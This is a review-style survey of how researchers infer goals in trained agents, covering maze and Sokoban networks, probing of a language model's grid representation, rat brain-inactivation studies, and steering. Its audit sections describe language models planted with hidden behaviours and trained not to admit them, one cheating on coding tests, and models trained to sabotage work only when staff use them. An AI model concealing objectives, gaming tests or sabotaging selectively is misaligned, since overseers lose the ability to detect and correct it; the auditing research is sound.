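The student infers that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to reach it. The first column supports the first half of this, since information about the item peaks in the convolutional layers and then declines. The second column supports the other half less clearly, because a probe can read the direction almost as well at layer 3a as at any later layer, and accuracy drops in between. The score for the first layer is also suspect, because several single channels there identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer could have used those channels, so its failure probably reflects a weakness of the probe.

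The first column may not record the agent's target. Keys disappear from the maze when the agent collects them, always in the same order, so a probe could predict the next item from which keys are left. To separate the target from this inventory, one could run the probe while the offset makes the agent pursue the green key with the blue one still in view. If the probe's output were then "green", it would be tracking something closer to a goal.

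### Targets and routes in a box-pushing network

In Heist and the cheese maze, researchers have to work out the agent's intended route from its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network in which researchers can see the route before the agent takes it. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Unlike the cheese agent, this network has a memory. It runs its three layers of 32 channels three times before each move and carries their contents over to the next move.

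Many of these channels stand for a direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Other channels do the same for the agent's own steps. Together, these path channels form a map of the agent's upcoming moves.

To build the map, the layers that process the image first create short path segments next to the boxes and the targets. Small grids of weights then extend each segment one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target, until the two meet. When a segment reaches a wall, negative values from the wall spread back along the segment and erase it, so that another route can grow in its place. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

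Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. By editing the path channels, they made the agent take a different move that they had chosen in 88.1% of cases. Edits based on probes from earlier work succeeded in 82.5% of cases for box moves but only 20.7% for the agent's own moves. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the moves.

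The network represents routes partly separately from targets. Another eight channels mainly mark targets, though some mark boxes or the agent, and they help stop a route from growing past its destination. This separation makes it possible to ask whether a failure comes from the target or the route, and in large levels it comes from the route. The network was trained on 10 by 10 grids. In much larger ones, the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, and its two ends never meet. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas before it had failed above 15 by 15. A larger increase could leave it stuck in a loop.

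The network failed on distant targets because it could not plan that far, and strengthening its planning was enough to fix the failures. Someone who saw only the failures might have concluded that the network had a weaker goal of reaching distant targets. The cheese agent's neglect of distant cheese could have a similar cause in its later layers. A good test would be to strengthen its route-finding without changing the cheese signal, but nobody has yet identified which weights to strengthen.

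Another experiment shows that an apparent preference can be misleading. The network usually takes the shortest route, which makes sense because each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it chose short routes because their two ends met sooner, not because it preferred short routes as such. They built a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13, and wrote both into the network's memory without their last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left out the last three squares of the longer route and the last two of the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

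In ordinary levels, an agent that valued short routes would behave almost identically to one that took the first route it found. Because the researchers knew how the routes grow, they knew where to look for a difference, and they then found it with a new behavioral test.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The evidence for the search is strong, and they found the same structures in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The evidence about the goal is weaker, because these experiments altered moves, routes and obstacles, but not the target. One could test the goal by writing a target into an empty square and checking whether the agent pushes a box there. The edit would have to change more than the eight target channels, because the image layers also start routes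 at the targets directly.

### Errors that fit a mistaken map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a language model's moves with its internal representation of the grid. The model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as rows of symbols and chose one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no inner walls to a full maze.

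On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, against 78.7% on the largest. Walls had a larger effect, with the share of optimal moves falling from 100% without walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Such a decline could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it pursues the goal less consistently.

To look for habits unrelated to the goal, the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder for an agent that is looking for the goal, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The cheese agent trained with cheese only in the top-right corner would fail this test, because rotating the maze would move the cheese out of the corner the agent tends to head for.

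The language model did tend to go for keys, even useless ones. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it toward the key. In grids with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must get the key before it can open a door. The model might have favored the key's side anyway, so it would help to know how often it chose the same path in the matching grids without a key.

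The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was poor at identifying walls, but it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, reconstruction accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. In contrast, a probe for the model's plan predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Its accuracy at predicting all of the next five moves was highest before the reasoning, at 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

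With a reconstructed grid in hand, the researchers could ask what the best move would have been if the grid had really looked like that. They measured how often this explained an error:

recovery = P(move is optimal on the reconstructed grid | move is not optimal on the real grid)

Recovery averaged 57.9% across the grid sizes, and the researchers conclude that many of the model's failures occur because it represents the grid incorrectly rather than because it isn't pursuing the goal.

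The idea is sound, but 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many errors would count as optimal by chance even on a wrong reconstruction. This may be why recovery was 88.4% on grids with few walls and only 37.4% in full mazes, which are the most similar to the cheese agent's mazes. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, but about 87% were optimal on the real one. If the probe had captured the grid as the model represented it, the moves should have fitted the reconstruction better than the real grid.

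The researchers attribute this to the probe often marking several neighboring squares as the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructions accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate makes it easier for any move to count as sensible. A fair control would test how many errors could be explained by a reconstruction from a different grid of the same size and density, with the same number of candidates.

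There is also little evidence that the decoded picture causes the moves. In small grids, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and a different move was best. Doing this at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while doing it at all layers at once always did. But replacing the activations for the grid at every layer is close to giving the model the other grid, so it reveals little more than moving the goal in the prompt would.

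In the cheese maze, by contrast, one activation in one layer could redirect the mouse. The language model's information about the goal seems to be spread over many layers, where probes can find it but a narrow edit can't change it. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no goal.

### Audits with a known answer

In all these cases, nobody knows for certain what the agent's goal is, so nobody can check whether a method has identified it correctly. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving a language model an objective and asking others to find it. If investigators who can examine the activations find it more often than those who can only talk to the model, the internal evidence helped.

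Even then, an investigator with an interpretability tool might do better only because the tool prompted better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, addressed this by controlling how much the models revealed about themselves. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed its own hidden rule, which used one to four of those pieces. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

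An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The table shows how often the investigator was right, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
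| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Asking the model worked best when it answered truthfully. When it didn't, relevance patching worked best, and the sparse autoencoder and several other tools added nothing reliable.

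Zhong and colleagues also worked out a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions already observed, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For an ideal investigator,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information that W adds about the decision once D, V and X are known. If I is zero, the tool can't improve the predictions. If I is 0.02 (measured with natural logarithms), the tool can improve them by at most 10 percentage points. Subtracting the cheese direction is close to the zero case, because an experimenter who had already watched the agent in the same maze without cheese would learn little more about its route from the subtraction.

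The gain from internal evidence also depends on how well the investigator uses the behavior and how much of it they see. A simple program that looked only at the ten decisions, but knew that the hidden rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Where the models gave false explanations, it scored about the same as relevance patching. When the investigator saw only three decisions, the advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points in the two conditions without a true explanation.

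The failure of the other tools is relevant to the cheese channels. For one set of models, Zhong and colleagues measured what determined the importance each tool assigned to a piece of information. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether the model's rule used that piece, and 3% on which piece it was. With the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, the figures were 2% and 47%, so it mostly registered what was in the input, whether or not that information mattered to the decision. A cheese channel would have the same limitation if it were equally active at cheese the mouse pursues and cheese it passes by.

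### Finding behaviors that models conceal

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set a task closer to a real audit. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model not to admit it. Combining two ways of instilling each behavior with two ways of training against confession produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

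With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which needed no access to activations, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied prompts, such as fragments of text for the target to complete. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than conversation, and the investigator often neglected them or used them badly.

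Tools that examined or changed activations helped mainly with models that were trained on documents describing the behavior and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which steered the target toward honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3% because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time investigating them.

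The investigator could also fail to use the right evidence after a tool found it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. These results therefore depend on both the investigator's skill and the value of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators improve, so the ranking of tools may change. They also cite an earlier audit in which behavior alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

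### Separating internals from training data

Training data is a third kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake its contribution for that of interpretability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. That count alone doesn't show how much each kind of evidence contributed.

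Later studies repeated the exercise with AI investigators. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a version of the target in which one hidden motivation produces dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Anyone who talks to the model for long enough will notice some of these habits, but finding the motivation that connects them is difficult. The problem is similar to working out whether the mouse's various routes serve a single goal.

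*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator that uncovered its target's hidden goal. The investigator could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the target's behavior. However, a search of the training data could have suggested the same hypothesis, so the investigator's success doesn't show that it needed the interpretability tools.

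Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, come closest to separating goals from skills. Their method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so the first copy learns to include more of it.

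Investigators with these descriptions found the cause of the planted misalignment more effectively than those with other tools. They didn't need the data that had caused it, and the describing model hadn't trained on that data either. So activations can reveal a hidden motivation by themselves, at least in this model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions are usually right about the general theme, and more reliable when the same claim recurs at neighboring words. But they also contain false details, so an investigator still has to check them in some other way.

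Activations can sometimes help researchers trace a behavior to the training data. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The model thus answered in Russian because of what it inferred about the user, and the training examples explained why it made that inference so readily.

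A model's behavior can also reveal what it was trained on. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, text completion worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents, with success rates above 80%. Given the start of a document, such a model may continue it in the style of its training documents. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that used activations helped with that behavior. Both successful methods used only the models' outputs, but they relied on traces of training that an ordinary test of the models' choices would not have shown.

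Most of these audits include only models with a problem to find, so they can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless one. For a separate exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor and an AI investigator had to identify the saboteurs. These models generally misbehaved only when Anthropic staff were using them, so a behavioral test would find nothing unless it recreated that setting.

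Planted objectives may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow retraining used to plant an objective changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. The cheese agent's tendency to head for the corner developed along with its ability to solve mazes, in the same weights and from the same rewards, so it may have left no such distinct trace.

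## Brain interventions in rats that learned a place or a turn

Neuroscientists have long combined behavioral tests with brain interventions. In one of the best-known cases, rats learn to find food in a maze. A rat that runs to the food every time may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned only to turn left at the junction. Psychologists argued over which through the 1940s and 1950s. Decades later, researchers repeated the maze test while temporarily silencing one brain region at a time, and found that a single rat could remember both the place and the turn.

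### The dispute over what a rat learns

Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that the main opponents were Clark Hull and Edward Tolman. Hull thought learning ties a response to a stimulus. In his theory, the probability of an action depends on the strength of that tie and on a drive such as hunger, and the animal needs no idea of what the action will bring. Tolman thought rats learn the layout of their surroundings and use this "cognitive map" to reach what they want.

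Tolman's group built a plus-shaped maze to compare the two theories. Rats started from the north or south arm and looked for food in the east or west arm. In one task, the food stayed in one place, so the correct turn depended on where the rat started. In the other, the food moved so that the same turn was always correct. The rats learned the first task much faster, and the group concluded that heading for a place was the simpler disposition.

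Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan soon found the opposite. Their rats always started from one arm and found food in another, so learning the place and learning the turn worked equally well. The only landmark was a reflective disc. When the experimenters moved it to the other side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. But even a rat that followed the disc might have learned only to run toward a shiny object, which hardly requires a mental map. Later researchers therefore put many objects around the maze and tested the rats by moving their starting point instead of the landmark.

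In this version, a rat might always start from the south and find food in the west arm, on its left. A rat that learned the place and a rat that learned the turn would behave identically during this training. On a probe trial, the experimenter starts the rat from the north, so that the west arm is on its right. A rat that learned the place now turns right into the west arm, while one that learned the turn goes left into the east arm.

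The experiments gave mixed results. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have and are not by nature place learners or turn learners. Plenty of objects around the maze favor going to the place, while bare surroundings, long training and stress tend to favor making the turn. After 1957, psychologists largely lost interest in which kind of learning was more natural. They still couldn't tell from the probe trial whether a rat that made the turn had also learned the place.

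### Silencing one region at a time

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*, studied the hippocampus, which earlier work had linked to memory for places, and the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum that earlier work had linked to habits. They trained rats to go from one starting arm to food in one goal arm, and gave each rat a probe trial from the opposite arm on day 8 and another on day 16.

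Shortly before each probe trial, they infused lidocaine into one of the two regions. Lidocaine, a local anesthetic, temporarily silences the tissue without destroying it. Control rats received an infusion without the drug. The table shows what most rats in each condition did.

| Region silenced during the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Went to the place | Made the turn |
| Hippocampus | No preference | Made the turn |
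| Caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

The control rats switched from the place to the turn as training went on. Asem and Holland later repeated this part of the experiment with 16 rats (*Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, 2013). On their first probe trial, 12 went to the place, and on their last, 13 made the turn.

The switch alone has at least two explanations. The turn habit might have replaced the memory of the place, or both might have been present with the habit in control. The result for the caudate nucleus on day 16 rules out the first. If the place memory had gone, the rats should have split about evenly between the arms once the habit was silenced. Instead, most went to where the food had been, which from the new starting point required a turn they had not practiced. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited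 in the Brain* describes the place memory as "un-masked".

The inactivation would have been much less informative without the probe trial. From the usual starting arm, a rat using either memory would have run to the food, so silencing one memory might not have visibly changed its behavior. The lidocaine was present only during the test, after the rats had learned the task, so it affected which memory they used rather than what they had learned.

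Packard and McGaugh reported that rats with the hippocampus inactivated on day 8 showed no preference between the place and the turn. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, overstate this result when they describe these rats as using the turn. If most of the rats had turned, the habit would already have been fully formed by day 8 but overridden by the place memory. An even split suggests that the habit was still weak, or that only some rats had it.

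### Double dissociation

Packard and McGaugh's result is a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs one ability and spares another, while a second intervention does the reverse. Silencing the hippocampus disrupted place-finding on day 8 but not the turn on day 16, while silencing the caudate nucleus disrupted the turn on day 16 but not place-finding on day 8.

The evidence would have been much weaker if only the hippocampal infusion had changed the rats' choices. Finding a place from a new direction may be harder than repeating a turn, so almost any disturbance to the brain might impair it first. The caudate infusion rules out this explanation, because the same drug in that region disrupted the supposedly easier turning while sparing the ability to find the place.

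Damage can even improve performance when the memory it removes is misleading. Geerts and colleagues discuss an experiment in which rats swam to a hidden platform that stayed at a fixed distance and direction from a landmark. The experimenters moved both at the start of each session. On the first trial after a move, rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster than intact rats, which lingered at its previous location.

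A later experiment by Packard strengthened each kind of learning rather than blocking it. After early training sessions, he infused glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to excite one another, into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Rats infused in the hippocampus mostly went to the place on both the early and the late probe trial, while rats infused in the caudate nucleus mostly made the turn on both. Because the infusions came after the training sessions, they must have affected how well the rats retained what they had learned rather than how they ran during those sessions.

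### Whether the food's value drives the action

A rat may head for the right place out of habit, just as it may turn left out of habit, rather than because it wants the food. Researchers test for this with outcome devaluation. After training, they make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill. They then see whether the animal still performs the action when no food is delivered. The animal has never received the devalued food after performing the action, so it can't have learned from experience that the action now leads to something it doesn't want. If it stops anyway, it must be using what it expects the action to produce.

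In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) combined this test with permanent damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the structure that includes the caudate nucleus. Rats with and without the damage learned to press a lever for sucrose. The reward became available only at intervals, a schedule known to produce habits. The researchers then made some rats dislike sucrose by giving them lithium chloride, which makes them ill.

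The intact rats kept pressing for sucrose they no longer wanted, while the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. Both groups had cut their sucrose consumption by a similar amount, so the damage had not made the aversion stronger. A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, closer to the middle of the brain. These rats did not significantly reduce their pressing, so the effect depended on where the damage was. In an earlier conference paper, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) reported that the rats with dorsolateral damage stopped pressing almost completely.

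Yin and colleagues conclude that when the habit system is disrupted, control reverts to a system that takes the outcome into account. "Reverts" may be too strong, because these rats had the damage before they learned to press and may never have formed a habit. Silencing the region after training, as Packard and McGaugh did, would show whether an intact rat with a firm habit still has an expectation about the outcome that it isn't using.

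Neither experiment shows whether going to a place is goal-directed in this sense. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) tested this in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* by combining devaluation with the probe trial. Before one probe trial, each of 24 rats had an hour of free access to the chocolate pellets it had been working for, and before another it had the same access to its ordinary food. Both meals reduced the rat's hunger, which on Hull's theory would make it less inclined to perform any action, but only the chocolate meal specifically reduced the appeal of the pellets.

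After the ordinary food, 14 rats went to the place and 10 made the turn. After the pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn. Kosaki and colleagues infer that the place strategy depends on the value of the food and the turn strategy does not, so more rats made the turn when the food was devalued.

But with only two arms to choose from, a rat that deliberately avoided the devalued pellets would have ended up in the same arm as one that made the turn out of habit. Kosaki and colleagues reply that reluctant rats should have been slower, and the difference in their times was not significant (11.7 seconds against 9.8). Their second experiment answers the objection better. They arranged the room to make its landmarks more useful, and the 10 intact rats mostly went to the place. Devaluing the food made these rats slower but didn't send them to the other arm, as it should have if rats avoid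 places that lead to unwanted food.

The same experiment included 12 rats with hippocampal damage, which mostly made the turn whether or not the food had lost its value. They had needed 29 trials on average to learn the task, compared with 32 for the intact rats, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their learning speed alone would not have shown that they had learned something different from the intact rats.

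### Challenges to the two-system account

Later experiments have complicated nearly every part of the simple account these results suggest, in which the hippocampus supports a flexible, goal-directed place strategy that training gradually replaces with a rigid turn habit based in the striatum.

Rats can also start by making the turn and later switch to the place, so a turn isn't always a late habit built up over an older place memory. When Asem and Holland flooded their maze, rats had to swim to a hidden platform instead of running to food. On the first probe trial, 8 of 10 rats in one group and 8 of 12 in another made the turn. By the end of training, 21 of the 24 rats with extended training went to the place. Asem and Holland suggest that being in the water may set off automatic movements, which the rats then learn quickly because escape reinforces them.

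The evidence linking turning to the dorsolateral striatum is also weaker than it first appeared. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (Khamassi and Humphries, 2012) lists several studies in which rats with damage there made the turn about as often as intact rats. One team repeated the result in a second group of animals, then used a new task to confirm that the rats were relying on the turn. In another of the studies, damage reduced turning only when the room had no landmarks.

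Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Yin and Knowlton (2004), in *Contributions of striatal subregions to place and response learning*, damaged the striatum before training. They gave the first probe trial after only 28 training trials, when even undamaged rats may not have formed much of a habit, though they also tested the rats later in training. Permanent damage also gives other brain regions time to learn the turn instead, whereas lidocaine silences a region that the rat was using until minutes before. But if other regions can learn the turn, the dorsolateral striatum is only one of the places where that memory can form.

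The turn is not always a habit. In *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, De Leonibus, Costantini and colleagues (2011) found that devaluing the food could affect the turn in mice, but no longer did after 61 days of training. Kosaki and colleagues object that the mice had encountered the devalued food in the maze, which could have punished the turn directly. Khamassi and Humphries cite evidence that place strategies can also become rigid, with well-trained animals returning to an old location after the reward has moved.

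Khamassi and Humphries therefore propose classifying behavior by how an animal uses information, rather than by whether the information is about places or turns. An animal using a model-based strategy predicts the outcome of each action and compares them, while one using a model-free strategy relies on a stored estimate of how well each action has worked in the past. Either strategy could take a rat to a place or make it turn left, so the probe trial alone doesn't show which one the rat is using.

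Geerts and colleagues keep the division between the two brain regions but make it more precise. In their computer model, the hippocampus learns M(s, s′), which measures how often the animal can expect to visit location s′ after being at s, with later visits counting for less. It learns the reward R(s′) at each location separately, and combines the two to give the value of being at s:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

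Suppose M is 0.9 for the food's location, the food is worth 10, and there is no reward anywhere else, so V is 9. If the food becomes worthless, R and V both fall to 0 without any further trips through the maze. The striatum's part of the model stores only the value of the turn, which stays high until the animal makes the turn and gets less reward than expected. The model averages the outputs of the two parts, giving more weight to whichever has recently predicted better.

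This model reproduces the shift that Packard and McGaugh found and the devaluation results of Kosaki and colleagues. However, it has a built-in preference for the striatum's less demanding computation, so the shift toward turning partly results from that assumption. Geerts and colleagues note that animals with hippocampal damage can often still learn which action produces which outcome. The hippocampus may therefore supply the map that a goal-directed rat uses, while other regions represent what the rat wants.

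In the cheese-seeking network, the edits that use the cheese and top-right directions are the closest counterparts to the two infusions, but they don't form a matching pair because the top-right direction can't remove the pull toward the corner. To copy Packard and McGaugh's design, researchers would need a second edit that blocks the trip to the corner and leaves cheese-seeking intact, and they would need to test both edits at the same decision squares. They would also need copies of the network saved early and late in training to find out whether one pull had come to mask another.

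## What a successful intervention does and does not prove

If researchers found an edit that blocked only the mouse's trip to the corner, they would have shown that the mouse's two pulls are separable, but not that either one is a goal. An edit can also redirect the mouse by changing a belief about the maze, pushing it toward one particular move, or switching on a part of the network that normally does nothing.

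### What would make an internal state a goal

Researchers have no agreed test for when an internal state counts as a goal, but some requirements follow from what goals are supposed to explain. The state should differ when the same agent pursues a different target. Later computation should use the state, because otherwise it can't direct behavior. The state should also be able to guide the agent to the target by different routes, as the rats' memory of the place did and their turn habit didn't.

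A belief can meet all of these requirements. The network's record of where the cheese is varies from maze to maze, affects the route and leads to different turns when the walls are different. To count as a goal, a state should also help determine whether the agent goes to a location, as well as represent what is there. If the mouse pursues one piece of cheese and passes another, a goal state should differ between the two even when the network has detected both equally well. By this standard, the cheese-tracking channels look more like a belief, as CatGoddess suspected.

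A lasting preference is harder to find in activations than a current destination. The maze agent has no memory, so anything that lasts from one maze to the next must be in its parameters, perhaps in the way later layers turn a cheese position into moves. An activation edit can change the agent's current destination without changing the preference that led the agent to choose it.

### Patterns in behavior or states inside the agent

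Some researchers doubt that a goal has to be an internal state. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) compares the search for internal goals with a purely behavioral approach, using the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. Under the behavioral definition it examines, an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing for that goal.

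On the behavioral view, a goal is a pattern in what an agent does across all situations. A mouse that follows a huge table of stored moves has the same goal as a mouse that plans its route, if both would make the same choices in every situation. On the internal view, a goal is a state that causes the choices, so the two mice might have different goals.

Edits also play a different role in the two views. Nobody can run the agent in every possible maze, so even someone who thinks of goals as patterns in behavior has a reason to study activations, which may help predict what the agent would do in untried mazes. But an edited network is a different system, so on the behavioral view its trip to an empty square is not part of the original agent's pattern, and matters only if it helps predict what the original agent would do. On the internal view, the trip directly tests what causes the agent's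 choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with both approaches. If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good for reaching cheese, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. The same applies when researchers delete the cheese from a maze or hide it with an edit. Behavior also fits many goals. A mouse that goes to the cheese may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or cheese it can eat right now.

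Goals are also hard to identify from a network's internals, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways and a goal may depend partly on the surroundings. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because the result depends on which model of goals and agents the researchers chose.

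To support their case against internal measures, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable because a network can realize each of them in so many ways.

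That conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so any difference in behavior between two networks must be reflected in their weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which task it had learned. The probes may have failed because networks don't share a common weight layout. For example, ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. A probe that compares networks weight by weight could therefore fail to detect that two of them learned the same task.

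The activation studies of the maze agent avoid this problem. Mini and colleagues compared one network's activations across different mazes, so channel 55 was the same channel every time. The problem would arise again if someone assumed that channel 55 also tracks the cheese in another of the 15 networks. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment also didn't test the method it was meant to challenge, because the earlier study they criticize trained its classifiers on activations. Their experiment is more relevant to lasting preferences, which have to be in the weights and may be hard to read there.

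Their evidence from biology is more relevant to activations. They cite research on mice whose brains tracked progress through a task, and suggest that an animal can reach its goals without any state that represents the goal. The Heist agent may be similar, if the offsets worked by changing its apparent progress through the key sequence.

### Changing a state or supplying an answer

Researchers can test whether a model's later computation uses a state if they know in advance what results to expect when it does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set up such a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part with four possible values, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which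 also depends on their order. They used two rules for updating the states, taken from the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

They made their edit just after the model had written the hidden bit. They left the text alone and changed the activations at that position as if the bit had the opposite value:

z′ = z + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s))

Here z is the original activation vector, μ(s) is the average vector for the current state s, and s′ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped. Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen directions. If the model computes from the edited state, its next hidden bit should be the one produced by applying the next move to s′.

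That happened in 80% of cases with Q8 and 91% with D8. Edits of the same kind in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16, produced the predicted bit only about 2% of the time.

The edit might still have pushed the model toward one answer regardless of the next move. Suppose one move flips the hidden bit, another leaves it alone, and the researchers change the bit from 0 to 1. A model that uses the new value should write 0 after the first move and 1 after the second, while an edit that simply favored writing 1 would produce 1 both times. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move. The share of answers matching the actual move exceeded the share matching the alternative by 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8. With two possible answers, that is about 79% against 21% in Q8 and 84% against 16% in D8.

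Another control copied in activations from a sequence that had really reached state s′ but continued differently. The model applied the current move in 80% of cases with Q8 and 90% with D8, and otherwise followed the copied sequence's continuation. The main results held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

The study also shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Shih and colleagues compared the original model, a version trained to give only the final state, and a version trained to write every state. Probes read the hidden bit perfectly in all three, which is unsurprising because the bit was printed in the text at that position. Only the version trained to write every state acted on the edited value, while the other two stayed at chance.

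### Steering at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then asked whether an ordinary steering vector also recreates a state that the model uses. In one example, the model saw ten pairs of English and Spanish words and then a new English word to translate. In some prompts, the researchers shuffled the Spanish words so they no longer matched the English ones. They built a steering vector by averaging the outputs of influential components over 45 prompts with correct translations, and added it while the model read a shuffled prompt.

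If the vector recreates the model's normal state when it translates, two other edits should also work. One copies in the activations from the matching correct prompt at the same layer. The other adds the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the two prompts. The table shows how much each edit increased the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the increase from copying the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

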